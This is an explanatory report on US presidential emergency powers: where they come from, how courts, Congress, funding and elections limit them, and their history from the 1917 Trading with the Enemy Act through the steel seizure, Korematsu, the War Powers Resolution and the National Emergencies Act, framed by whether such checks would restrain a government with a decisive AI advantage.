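# US Executive and Emergency Powers under National Security Justifications, and Whether They Would Be Limited under a Decisive AI Advantage

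## How a US president gains emergency powers, and what can limit them

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government may use only in a crisis, such as a war, an epidemic or a natural disaster. In the United States, most come from laws passed by Congress. Many of these laws give the president powers that become available when he or she declares an emergency, while others require no declaration. Presidents have also sometimes claimed the power to act without a statute. Four laws matter most here. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how emergencies begin and end. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president block or regulate foreign transactions. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give government orders priority and steer industry. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a time limit on fighting that Congress has not authorized.

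A US government with a decisive AI advantage would also have these powers. Such an advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for its holder to prevail over any rival, or over all of them together. Foreign rivals could no longer restrain a state with that lead, so the only remaining restraints would be its own courts, legislature and elections. Whether to trust such a state therefore depends largely on whether those restraints would hold.

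### Where the powers come from

The Constitution gives the president less emergency power than people tend to assume. As commander in chief, the president can repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress and direct a war once it has begun. But the Constitution contains no separate rules for emergencies. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told a Senate committee that the constitutions of at least 172 other countries have such rules (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2024). The US Constitution's few crisis provisions give power to Congress, such as the power to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention. The Supreme Court rejected a broader theory of inherent emergency power in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the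 steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case ranked presidential power by whether Congress had approved, kept silent or objected. How much inherent power remains is unsettled, and the Court has offered little guidance since.

A second source is the body of statutes that are always in force, which the president can use without declaring a national emergency. The Insurrection Act, whose oldest parts date from 1792, allows a president to send federal troops into American cities to put down unrest. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president limit imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. Most of the Defense Production Act is also in this group. Some of these laws have their own triggers. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, for example, requires a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion".

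The third source is the set of statutes that become available only when a president makes such a declaration. The president publishes it and names the provisions he intends to use. The National Emergencies Act gives him access to provisions throughout the federal code but adds no powers of its own. The Brennan Center counts 137 of these provisions, plus 13 that become available only if Congress declares the emergency, for a total of 150. Of the 137, by Goitein's breakdown, 99 require only the president's signature. Another 13 require a formality, such as a certificate of necessity from an agency head, whom the president could simply order to sign it. The other 25 have a more substantial condition. No law defines "emergency", as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* explains, so in practice the president decides what counts as one.

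Many of the 137 are mundane. Some are not:

- Once the president proclaims a national emergency, he may close radio stations or place them under a federal department, with compensation to the owners, under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*. If he proclaims a "state or threat of war", he may do the same to facilities for wire communication. Congress added that second power in 1942, and Goitein thinks it could arguably reach internet traffic.
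- IEEPA permits the president to freeze the assets of people inside the United States, citizens included, if he deems it necessary to meet a foreign threat. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 the government used it on several Muslim American charities without telling them the reasons or giving them a hearing. Several shut down, and the government never had to prove its case in court.
- One provision lets the president suspend the ban on testing chemical or biological agents on people who do not know about it.

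Presidents have never used nearly 70% of these powers, according to Goitein's 2024 testimony.

### Conditions, deadlines and money

Six things can stop or shorten a president's use of such powers: conditions in the statute, expiry dates, control of funding, lawsuits, termination votes in Congress, and elections. They vary a good deal in strength.

Section 606 allows the president to take over the wires only during a state or threat of war, and no other emergency is enough. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes a much weaker condition in the Defense Production Act, where a waiver removes limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only a declared national emergency, so a court arguably has no standard to apply.

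Expiry dates are weak limits when the president can extend them alone. An emergency under the 1976 law ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. On November 5, 2026, the Brennan Center counted 51 emergencies in force, the oldest declared over Iran in 1979, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). A deadline that only Congress can extend is a stronger limit. In 2025, President Trump took control of the police in Washington, DC, under a law with a 30-day limit that only Congress could extend. He said he would declare a national emergency if Congress did not extend it, but Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that none of the 137 emergency powers gives a president authority over that police force.

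Funding is potentially a stronger limit, because inaction by Congress works against the president. The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved, so a deployment or program that Congress declines to fund should run out of money. But presidents can sometimes redirect money that Congress has already approved for something else. When Congress refused to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, Trump declared an emergency in 2019 and moved military construction funds to the project.

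### What courts will and will not decide

Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* that congressional oversight has collapsed and that judges are now the only institutional check on aggressive domestic use of emergency statutes. But a challenger has to overcome several obstacles to get a ruling.

A person who sues must first establish standing by showing a concrete injury that a court can remedy. An importer who paid an unlawful tariff can do so, but merely believing that the president broke the law is not enough. Some of those who sued over the border wall struggled to show such an injury. Chachko observes that emergency orders once fell mainly on foreigners with few ties to the country but now also fall on American companies. This makes suits easier, because those companies have good lawyers and can raise the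 full range of constitutional arguments.

Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide disputes that, in their view, the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Judges often treat emergency declarations this way, as Diamond notes. A suit arguing that no emergency exists will therefore usually fail, but one arguing that the statute does not permit the president's action has a fair chance.

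Deference is milder because the court still hears the case, but it gives heavy weight to the executive's judgment, especially on security, where officials have information that judges lack. In several recent cases under the Alien Enemies Act, judges concluded that they could interpret the statute but had to accept the president's version of the facts. But in 2025 a federal judge in Oregon, also applying a deferential standard, blocked the deployment of National Guard troops to Portland because the president's claims did not match conditions in the city.

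The major questions doctrine, by contrast, can limit these powers. Courts that apply it require clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute to grant power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2023 against President Biden's plan to cancel student debt, which relied on a law for national emergencies. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six agreed that an ordinary reading of the statute supported that result, and only three also relied on the doctrine.

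Chachko thinks the doctrine is a poor fit for emergency laws, because a response to a real crisis is nearly always significant and Congress writes emergency statutes broadly precisely because it cannot foresee what a crisis will need. She would have judges ask whether a narrower law normally governs the subject and, if so, presume that the emergency law does not override it. Goitein finds it hard to imagine the Court using the doctrine against military or law enforcement powers, so she worries that it might disable the powers meant for economic and social relief and leave the coercive ones intact. The Court has since complicated that prediction by tentatively concluding, in *Trump v. Illinois*, that the president lacked statutory authority to put the National Guard under federal control for immigration enforcement in Illinois.

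### The arithmetic of a veto

Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution in both chambers, but the president can veto it. The 1976 law originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's approval, until a 1983 Supreme Court ruling prevented this. A president will usually veto a resolution against an emergency he wants to keep, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member votes, that means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators.

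So 146 representatives are enough to save the president's action, because the other 289 are one too few to override a veto. In the Senate, 34 are enough, and they could come from as few as 17 states. The president needs only one of these two groups, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if the other 66 and the entire House vote to end it.

Congress tried twice in 2019 to end Trump's border wall emergency. The House passed a resolution in February and the Senate followed in March, with twelve Republican senators in favor. Both chambers passed a second resolution in September. Trump vetoed both, and Congress failed to override either veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution, having already promised to end the emergency the following month.

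Reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency lapses unless a majority votes to keep it. The numbers then look quite different:

| With every member voting | Emergency lasts until Congress ends it | Emergency lapses unless Congress renews it |
|---|---|---|
| House votes the president needs | 146 | 218 |
| Senate votes the president needs | 34 | 51, or 50 and the vice president |
| Chambers he must win | Either one | Both |
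| Result if Congress never votes | Emergency continues | Emergency ends |

The right-hand column assumes that senators cannot filibuster the renewal, and the main reform bills would bar them from doing so. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the best known of these, the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. A Senate committee backed the bill in 2019 with support from both parties, and the House passed a larger package containing a version of it in 2021, but it never became law. The U.S. House's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a draft from June, would likewise end an emergency unless Congress enacts a resolution renewing it. The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver would allow only 10 to 14 days, according to EconoTimes. They also want judges to stop deferring,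 according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

But a president can veto the reform too, and the same 34 senators can keep the old rule in place by sustaining that veto. Many of the bills also exempt emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone, although of the 79 declarations presidents had made by May 2024, 72 were mainly to impose sanctions under IEEPA and related laws.

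Voters can also limit emergency powers by electing a new president, who can revoke every emergency the last one declared. Biden ended the border wall emergency this way. An election is slower than a vote in Congress, but it can lead to the end of all these emergencies at once. This check works only if presidents don't use emergency powers to interfere with the election itself. Morales-Doyle (2026), in *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections*, concludes that no law lets a president seize voting machines or send troops to the polls. But after the 2020 election, one of Trump's lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under IEEPA, and Goitein writes that Trump seriously considered it.

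### The case for leaving the president room

The argument for executive discretion is older than any of these statutes. Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), argued that one person can act faster and more secretly than any assembly can. He added that voters can hold one person responsible more easily than a group whose members blame each other.

Much of the case for these powers is hard to dispute. Even Goitein, who criticizes how presidents have used them, compares them to an advance medical directive, in which people leave instructions for a time when they may be unable to give any. If Congress debated in public whether to freeze a terrorist group's accounts, the group would move its money before the vote. Defenders can also point out that until 2019 presidents rarely declared emergencies except to impose sanctions, and that most of the exceptions followed sudden events such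 as the September 11 attacks or Hurricane Katrina. A short deadline for Congress to renew an emergency could also let opponents trade their votes for unrelated concessions in the middle of a crisis.

Critics answer that the same official decides whether an emergency exists and gains power from it. They add that the need for speed fades quickly, since Congress passed the 342-page USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11. Secrecy also weakens the accountability that Hamilton promised, because voters cannot judge orders they never see. The executive branch keeps papers called presidential emergency action documents, and Goitein had to ask Congress to require the branch to disclose them even to congressional oversight committees.

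In some states, a governor's emergency declaration already expires unless the legislature extends it. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to set that limit at 21 days. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed a similar limit of about 14 days for governors who declare emergencies over AI, and argued that it would not stop anyone from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. That is a good answer to concerns about speed if a later vote can still undo what the executive did in those two weeks, which is possible for a frozen bank account but not for a missile strike.

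## War statutes and the steel seizure, 1917 to 1952

Most of today's economic emergency powers trace back to the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Section 5(b) let the president regulate foreign exchange, the export and hoarding of gold and silver, and transfers of credit between the United States and any foreign country. It exempted transactions wholly inside the United States and seemed meant only for wartime, but Congress set no end date. When Congress ended many other war powers in 1921, it kept this act because a federal custodian still held a great deal of property under it, according to the House Committee on International Relations report *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977).

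### The bank closure of 1933

The section was therefore still in force when depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks in early 1933. On March 6, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed a national emergency and closed the country's banks for four days. He cited section 5(b), although the country was at peace and most of the business he stopped was domestic.

Congress met on March 9 and supplied the missing authority in about eight hours. No committee reported on the bill, and it was not in print when members voted. It amended section 5(b) so that the president could use it in wartime or "during any other period of national emergency declared by the President" (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Emergency Powers*, 1996). The amendment also dropped the exemption for domestic transactions. Another clause approved everything Roosevelt had done under the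 section since March 4 and everything he might do under it later. Within months he barred Americans from privately owning gold coins and bullion.

The closure worked as crisis management, and depositors brought their money back when the banks reopened. But Congress had put no time limit on the new power and had let the president decide when an emergency existed.

Roosevelt continued to act first and get approval afterwards. In April 1940 he began freezing the American assets of countries that Germany had occupied, so that the occupiers could not force the owners to withdraw them, and Congress ratified the freeze in May. In August 1941 he used the section to control consumer credit, which required reading "banking institutions" to include a shop that sold durable goods on credit. Congress ratified that in December. Each vote made the action lawful and gave the president's lawyers less reason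 to worry about the statute's text the next time.

States of emergency also lasted longer than the events that prompted them. President Truman declared one over the Korean War in December 1950, and President Johnson relied on it in 1968 to restrict American companies' investments abroad. In 1977 it was still the legal basis for the embargoes on Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. The House Committee on International Relations concluded that section 5(b) had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority". Later that year Congress replaced the section's peacetime powers with IEEPA, and the section again applies only "during the time of war".

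### Curtiss-Wright and the "sole organ"

In 1934 Congress authorized the president to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Roosevelt imposed one, and prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to the president. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. This holding was enough to decide the case because Roosevelt had acted under a statute.

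Justice George Sutherland's opinion went much further. He wrote that power over foreign affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the Union and so did not depend on the Constitution's grants of power. He also called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. These remarks were dicta, statements that the court did not need to reach its result and that do not bind later courts.

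Sutherland took the phrase "sole organ" from a speech that John Marshall, later chief justice, gave as a congressman in 1800. The executive branch has relied on the phrase to claim powers that neither Congress nor the courts can limit. *The "Sole Organ" Doctrine* (Fisher 2006) argues that the speech, read in context, does not support this claim. Marshall was defending President John Adams, who had carried out existing law by extraditing a man under a treaty. He also said in the speech that Congress could "unquestionably" prescribe how the president was to do this. Sutherland's history is also doubtful, because individual states raised navies and sent agents abroad during the Revolution. Sloane (2011) writes that, with very few exceptions, legal scholars of every political leaning think the broad thesis is misguided.

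Justice Jackson made the narrower legal point in a footnote to his opinion in the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He wrote that *Curtiss-Wright* had at most suggested that a president might act abroad without Congress, not that he might act against a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court dismissed the broad language in *Curtiss-Wright* as dicta, as Temple Law School's *Three Quick Thoughts of Zivotofsky* notes. But the president won that case, and the commentary *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* argues that the old dicta still influenced the rest of the opinion.

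### The internment of Japanese Americans

On February 19, 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude people from areas they designated. Congress ratified the order within about a month (Fisher 2023, *Supreme Court Errors That Persist*) and made it a crime to disobey the commanders. General John DeWitt, the commander on the West Coast, imposed a curfew on people of Japanese descent and then ordered them out. The government held about 120,000 people in camps, most of them American citizens.

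The Court upheld the curfew unanimously in *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943). The next year it heard the case of Fred Korematsu, a citizen convicted of staying in his home area after DeWitt ordered him to leave. Justice Hugo Black began the majority opinion in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) by promising "the most rigid scrutiny" of any law that burdens one race. He then accepted the military's word that it could not quickly separate disloyal people from loyal ones. Six justices upheld the conviction.

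The majority also limited its ruling to the order to leave. It declined to rule on detention because prosecutors had not charged Korematsu with refusing to report to a camp. Justice Owen Roberts replied in dissent that one order had forbidden Korematsu to leave the area while another forbade him to stay, so his only lawful choice was to report for confinement. On the same day, in a case brought by Mitsuye Endo, the Court ruled unanimously that the government could not keep holding a citizen it admitted was loyal. By then the ruling changed little for the government, since the army had announced the day before that it would lift the exclusion.

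The government had also misled the Court about the facts. DeWitt's official report claimed that Japanese Americans had signaled to enemy submarines from the shore. Justice Department lawyers knew that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had rejected that claim. They drafted a footnote to warn the justices, but the department rewrote it without the warning. In *Confession of Error* (2011), Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal admitted that his wartime predecessor had also withheld a naval intelligence report, which found that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans posed a potential threat and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. Federal courts threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1984 and both of Gordon Hirabayashi's by 1987.

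One court in the 1980s thought candor would have changed the result. But Justice Frank Murphy recognized in 1944, from the public record alone, that much of the government's case was unsound. His dissent pointed out that DeWitt's own report called Japanese Americans "an enemy race" and cited no reliable evidence that they were generally disloyal. Jackson's dissent was more pessimistic. He thought judges had no means of testing a general's claim of necessity, and he feared that if they endorsed it anyway, the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon", a phrase quoted in FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary*. Fisher finds this reasoning odd, since nothing compels a judge to defer to a general's prejudice.

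The Supreme Court did not disown *Korematsu* until *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it upheld, by five votes to four, President Trump's ban on travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, writing that the majority had accepted a thin claim of national security just as the *Korematsu* Court had. *Is Korematsu Good Law?* (2019) calls the overruling empty because the Court never specified which of *Korematsu*'s propositions it was rejecting. Arguably the most important of these was deference to the executive's account of a threat, which the Court did not clearly give up, and it did not mention *Hirabayashi*.

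### Korea, a war without a declaration

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman sent in air and naval forces within days and ground troops soon after. He never asked Congress to declare war or otherwise authorize the fighting. The United Nations Security Council had called on its members to help the South, and the administration held that this call and the president's power as commander in chief gave him sufficient authority. A State Department memorandum listed 85 earlier occasions on which presidents had used force without Congress.

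Most of those were minor, such as landings to protect Americans abroad. Korea was a major war, with more than 108,000 American casualties in its first two years. Because it was so large, later presidents could cite it as precedent for almost any smaller operation.

Congress helped set the precedent by paying for the war. Military appropriations rose from an average of under $13 billion a year before the invasion to $48 billion for fiscal year 1951 and $60 billion for 1952, and Congress also extended the draft. Defenders of presidential power can fairly call that approval, but few members of Congress will refuse to supply soldiers who are already under fire, which is a different decision from whether to send them.

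No court ruled on whether the Korean War was legal either. The justices came closest in the steel case, where the government argued that Truman had lawfully sent troops to Korea on his own authority and could therefore seize the mills that supplied them. Jackson wrote that no doctrine would seem to him "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president enlarge his power at home by sending troops abroad on his own authority. He contrasted it with Jefferson's 1801 message to Congress, which reported that the navy had disarmed and released a captured Tripolitan ship because Congress had not authorized it to go beyond defense. But he expressly declined to decide whether the war in Korea was legal.

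### The seizure of the steel mills

The seizure arose from a dispute over pay and working conditions. In December 1951 the steelworkers' union announced a strike, and Truman referred the matter to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union put off its strike for 99 days in all. The board reported in March 1952. The union accepted its proposals, but the companies rejected them. Truman would not grant the companies the large price increase they wanted, because he thought it would wreck his controls on inflation.

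On April 8, a few hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. He based the order on the Constitution, the laws in general and his position as commander in chief, and cited no particular statute.

Congress had given him at least three other courses:

- Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 he could have appointed a board of inquiry and then asked a court to halt the strike for 80 days. Truman had vetoed that act and Congress had overridden him. His lawyers argued that the union's 99-day delay had already achieved more than an injunction would have.
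- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory government order for military goods, but he had to place the order first.
- The Defense Production Act let him take property through a formal process. The government called that process "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

None of these statutes authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills. His case was weaker still because Congress, while debating Taft-Hartley, had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize struck plants.

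Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21, saying that Congress could reject his action. Congress did nothing. The companies sued, and in the district court a Justice Department lawyer argued that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. On April 30, the judge ruled against the government on every point. An appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3 and heard argument on May 12.

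The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, 55 days after the seizure, by a vote of 6 to 3. Annenberg Classroom lists Black, Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson, Burton and Clark in the majority. In a short opinion for the Court, Black wrote that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither supported this order. He reasoned that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do.

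The six justices in the majority disagreed about the president's emergency powers. Each of the five besides Black wrote separately, and according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Justice Tom Clark thought a president had independent power in a grave emergency but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do when facing an imminent invasion. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two others, listed presidents who had acted first and won approval later, including Lincoln, who seized railroad and telegraph lines leading to Washington. Clark and the three dissenters thus made four votes for some kind of inherent emergency power, one short of a majority. Truman might well have won if Congress had never legislated about strikes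 and seizures.

Truman gave the mills back the same day. The workers walked out, and the strike lasted 53 days.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied far more on Jackson's opinion than on Black's. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended a presidential seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941, and the government quoted that defense against him in the steel case. He replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's claims as authority, even if the judge had been that advocate.

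In Jackson's ranking, presidential power is greatest when Congress has approved, because the president then has his own powers plus all those that Congress can delegate. Jackson's main example was *Curtiss-Wright*, where a statute authorized the arms ban. He also listed *Hirabayashi*, which shows that a ranking based on whether Congress and the president agree offers no protection to a minority that both have decided to harm.

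When Congress has been silent, the president can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may share authority or it may be uncertain which of them holds it. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus during the Civil War is an example. The Constitution does not say who may suspend habeas corpus, and Lincoln did not wait for Congress, which ratified his action in 1863. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more often than legal theory would.

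Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" because the president is acting against the will of Congress. The president then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any powers Congress has over the subject, and a court can side with him only by holding that Congress may not legislate on the matter. Presidents rarely win such cases, but one did in *Zivotofsky*, where the Court refused to enforce a law on how passports describe people born in Jerusalem. Swaine's *Zivotofsky and the “Own Voice” Doctrine* treats that result as a rare exception in a category where Congress almost always prevails.

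Much depends on which category a judge chooses, and the statutes do not always determine that choice. Vinson thought the same Congress had shown support for Truman. It had voted for weapons, aid to allies and price controls. These programs would fail without steel, and in his view the president was keeping them running until Congress could act.

Jackson also considered how Germany and Britain had handled emergency powers. Germany's constitution of 1919 let its president suspend individual rights in a crisis, and governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended for good. Britain gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament could remove those ministers from office. Jackson concluded that a free country can have emergency powers only if someone other than the executive controls them. He doubted that judges could do this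 alone, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

### Why Truman lost, and why he obeyed

The clearest reason Truman lost is that Congress had already legislated. The justices did not have to decide how much power a president has in a true emergency, or whether this was one. The government's sworn statements about the need for steel went unanswered, including the defense secretary's testimony that 84% of the output of certain alloy steels went into military goods, but Truman could lose even if they were all true. In *Korematsu*, by contrast, Congress had backed the president, so the challenge depended largely on military facts that the government controlled.

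The plaintiffs also mattered. The steel companies had lost control of valuable property, which was a clear, concrete injury, and they hired John W. Davis, a former solicitor general and presidential candidate. They got a final ruling in under two months. Korematsu had to break the law and be convicted before he could test it, and his case took about two and a half years and ended in defeat.

Truman was also unpopular, with a Gallup approval rating of 22% in February 1952. This probably hurt him more in Congress than at the Court. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's own four appointees voted against him. When Roosevelt closed the banks without clear authority, Congress gave him a statute within days. Justice William O. Douglas noted that Congress could ratify a seizure afterwards, but it passed no such law in the almost eight weeks Truman had to get one.

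Finally, the seizure was domestic. Jackson said he would give a president the "widest latitude" in commanding force against the outside world, but none when the president turned it on a lawful labor dispute. The seizure was also easy to undo, because Truman's order had left the companies' own managers running the mills. He could comply with the ruling by telling Sawyer to return the mills. To obey a ruling against the Korean War, he would have had to bring home an army in the middle of the fighting, and no justice proposed such a ruling.

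## Congress rewrites the rules, 1973 to 1977

For twenty years after the steel case, Congress did little to take back the powers it had given presidents. The Vietnam War changed that. In 1970 President Nixon sent troops into Cambodia without asking Congress, and some senators began to wonder what else a president could do alone. Over the next few years Congress learned that he had also bombed Cambodia in secret, and the Watergate scandal forced him to resign. Between 1973 and 1977 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

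### Four emergencies and 470 provisions

In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, proposed studying what would happen if the government ended the emergency Truman had declared over Korea. As far as the Senate knew, that was the only emergency still in force. The next year the Senate set up a special committee with four members from each party. Mathias and Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, co-chaired it.

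The committee soon found three more emergencies. The oldest dated from March 9, 1933, the week Roosevelt closed the banks, so most Americans alive in the 1970s had spent their whole lives under a state of emergency. Nixon had declared the other two, in March 1970 over a postal strike and in August 1971 over currency and trade.

Nobody in the government had a complete list of the powers that came with these declarations. The committee began with a figure of at least 200. Its staff searched the U.S. Code on an Air Force computer system in Colorado for phrases such as "national emergency", "invasion" and "insurrection", and got several thousand hits. Two teams separately weeded out the trivial ones, and the staff checked the rest by hand against the original statutes. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) put the total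 at 470.

That number overstates how many powers a declaration made available. The Senate Committee on Government Operations noted that the list also covered similar powers that needed no declaration. (Its report is in the White House file that opens with Cannon (1976), *Enrolled Bill H.R. 3884 National Emergencies Act*, a memo advising President Ford to sign the later bill.) One of the special committee's examples was a section of the Insurrection Act, which a president can use without declaring a national emergency.

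Other examples did depend on an emergency or a threat of attack. In an emergency, the president could send military personnel to help any foreign country "in military matters". The Pentagon answered that it had used this law only for noncombatant advisers, but the law's wording set no such limit. If the president found that an attack threatened the country, he could stop publishing his regulations, and the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency feared that this could lead to secret laws. The law that had made it a crime to disobey the commanders who removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast had also not been repealed. In their foreword to the committee's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), the chairmen warned that the powers together gave a president "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes".

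The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers put most of the blame on Congress, which had voted for every one of these powers, usually in a crisis and on a bill that the executive branch had drafted. Presidents later used some of these laws for purposes far from the original ones. Congress passed the Feed and Forage Act of 1861 so that the cavalry could buy feed for its horses while Congress was out of session. A century later, presidents used it to pay for marines in Lebanon and troops in Southeast Asia. In their foreword to the committee's *Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (1974), Church and Mathias complained that these laws gave Congress no means of ending the "temporary" emergencies behind them.

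### The War Powers Resolution

Congress dealt with war first. The Senate wanted to list the only situations in which a president could use force without a declaration of war, and to tie every other part of the bill to that list. The House bill had no such list. The compromise kept a shorter list in section 2(c) of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), under the heading "Purpose and Policy". It names a declaration of war, specific authorization by statute, and an attack on the United States or its forces. No later section depends on the list, and the chapter *War Powers Act* in Deschler's Precedents, an official collection of House precedents, infers that it does not cover every case in which a president may act. In practice, then, any limit on the president has to come from the procedures in the rest of the resolution.

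The first requirement of the War Powers Resolution is that the president consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained at the time that this meant asking members for advice while the decision was still open, not just informing them of it. But the text does not define consultation, and a president who skips it faces no automatic consequence, as the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) points out.

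If Congress has not declared war, the president must then send a written report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours. Section 4(a)(1) requires a report when forces enter hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must also report when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country, or when he substantially enlarges a combat force already there, but only a report required under section 4(a)(1) starts the 60-day deadline for withdrawal. The 60 days run from the day that report is due, even if the president never sends it.

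Section 5(b) requires the president to stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorizes the fighting, extends the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops if he certifies in writing that their safety requires it. If forces enter combat on June 1, the report is due by June 3. Without approval from Congress, the fighting must stop by August 2, or by September 1 with the full extension.

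Section 5(c) let Congress order forces out of unauthorized hostilities abroad at any time, even before the deadline, by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

Section 8 rules out the two main arguments for Truman's right to fight in Korea, that the United Nations had called for help and that Congress had funded the war. No treaty or spending bill counts as permission to fight unless Congress passes a law that specifically authorizes the use of force and states that it is meant to do so. Section 8 also states that the resolution gives the president no new power. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* reports that some people still read the 60-day limit as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason.

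Nixon vetoed the resolution on October 24, 1973. In the White House's *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542* (1973), he argued that a statute could not take away powers that the Constitution gives the president. He also predicted that an enemy would put off serious negotiations until the 60 days ran out, and that the United States could be pushed to escalate in order to finish before the deadline. He claimed that the resolution would have complicated or prevented the American response to several crises, including the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba lasted only about four weeks, well within the deadline, so that example supports Nixon's claim only if section 2(c) strictly limits when a president may act.

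Nixon seems to have objected most to Congress being able to end a military operation "merely by doing nothing and sitting still". He thought members should have to vote yes or no. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so Congress has not agreed to a war if it does nothing.

Congress did not clearly have the votes to override Nixon. The House had approved the final text on October 12 by 238 to 123, three votes short of two-thirds. Eight days later Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired, which probably cost him support. On November 7 the House overrode the veto by 284 to 135, with four votes to spare, and the Senate by 75 to 18, with 13 to spare.

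### The National Emergencies Act

The special committee introduced its own bill in August 1974, under which states of emergency would have ended automatically. In October the sponsors reached a compromise with the Ford administration and replaced automatic termination with a congressional review every six months. Reformers who now want emergencies to lapse without a vote are proposing something close to the provision the sponsors dropped.

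The Senate passed the compromise without dissent. The House did not act on it that year because its Judiciary Committee was busy with Nixon's impeachment and the confirmation of a new vice president. In September 1975 the House passed its own version by 388 to 5, after adding an amendment from Representative Spark Matsunaga that made each emergency lapse unless the president publicly renewed it. Ford signed the bill on September 14, 1976.

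Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976) set out this procedure:

1. The president declares a national emergency, sends the declaration to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. He names the statutes he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later order. Until he names a power, he cannot use it.
3. He keeps a file of his significant orders, sends them to Congress and reports every six months on what the emergency has cost.
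4. At least once every six months, each chamber meets to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
5. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before that date, publishes a notice that it will continue.
6. The president can end it earlier by proclamation. As first written, the act also let Congress end it by concurrent resolution.

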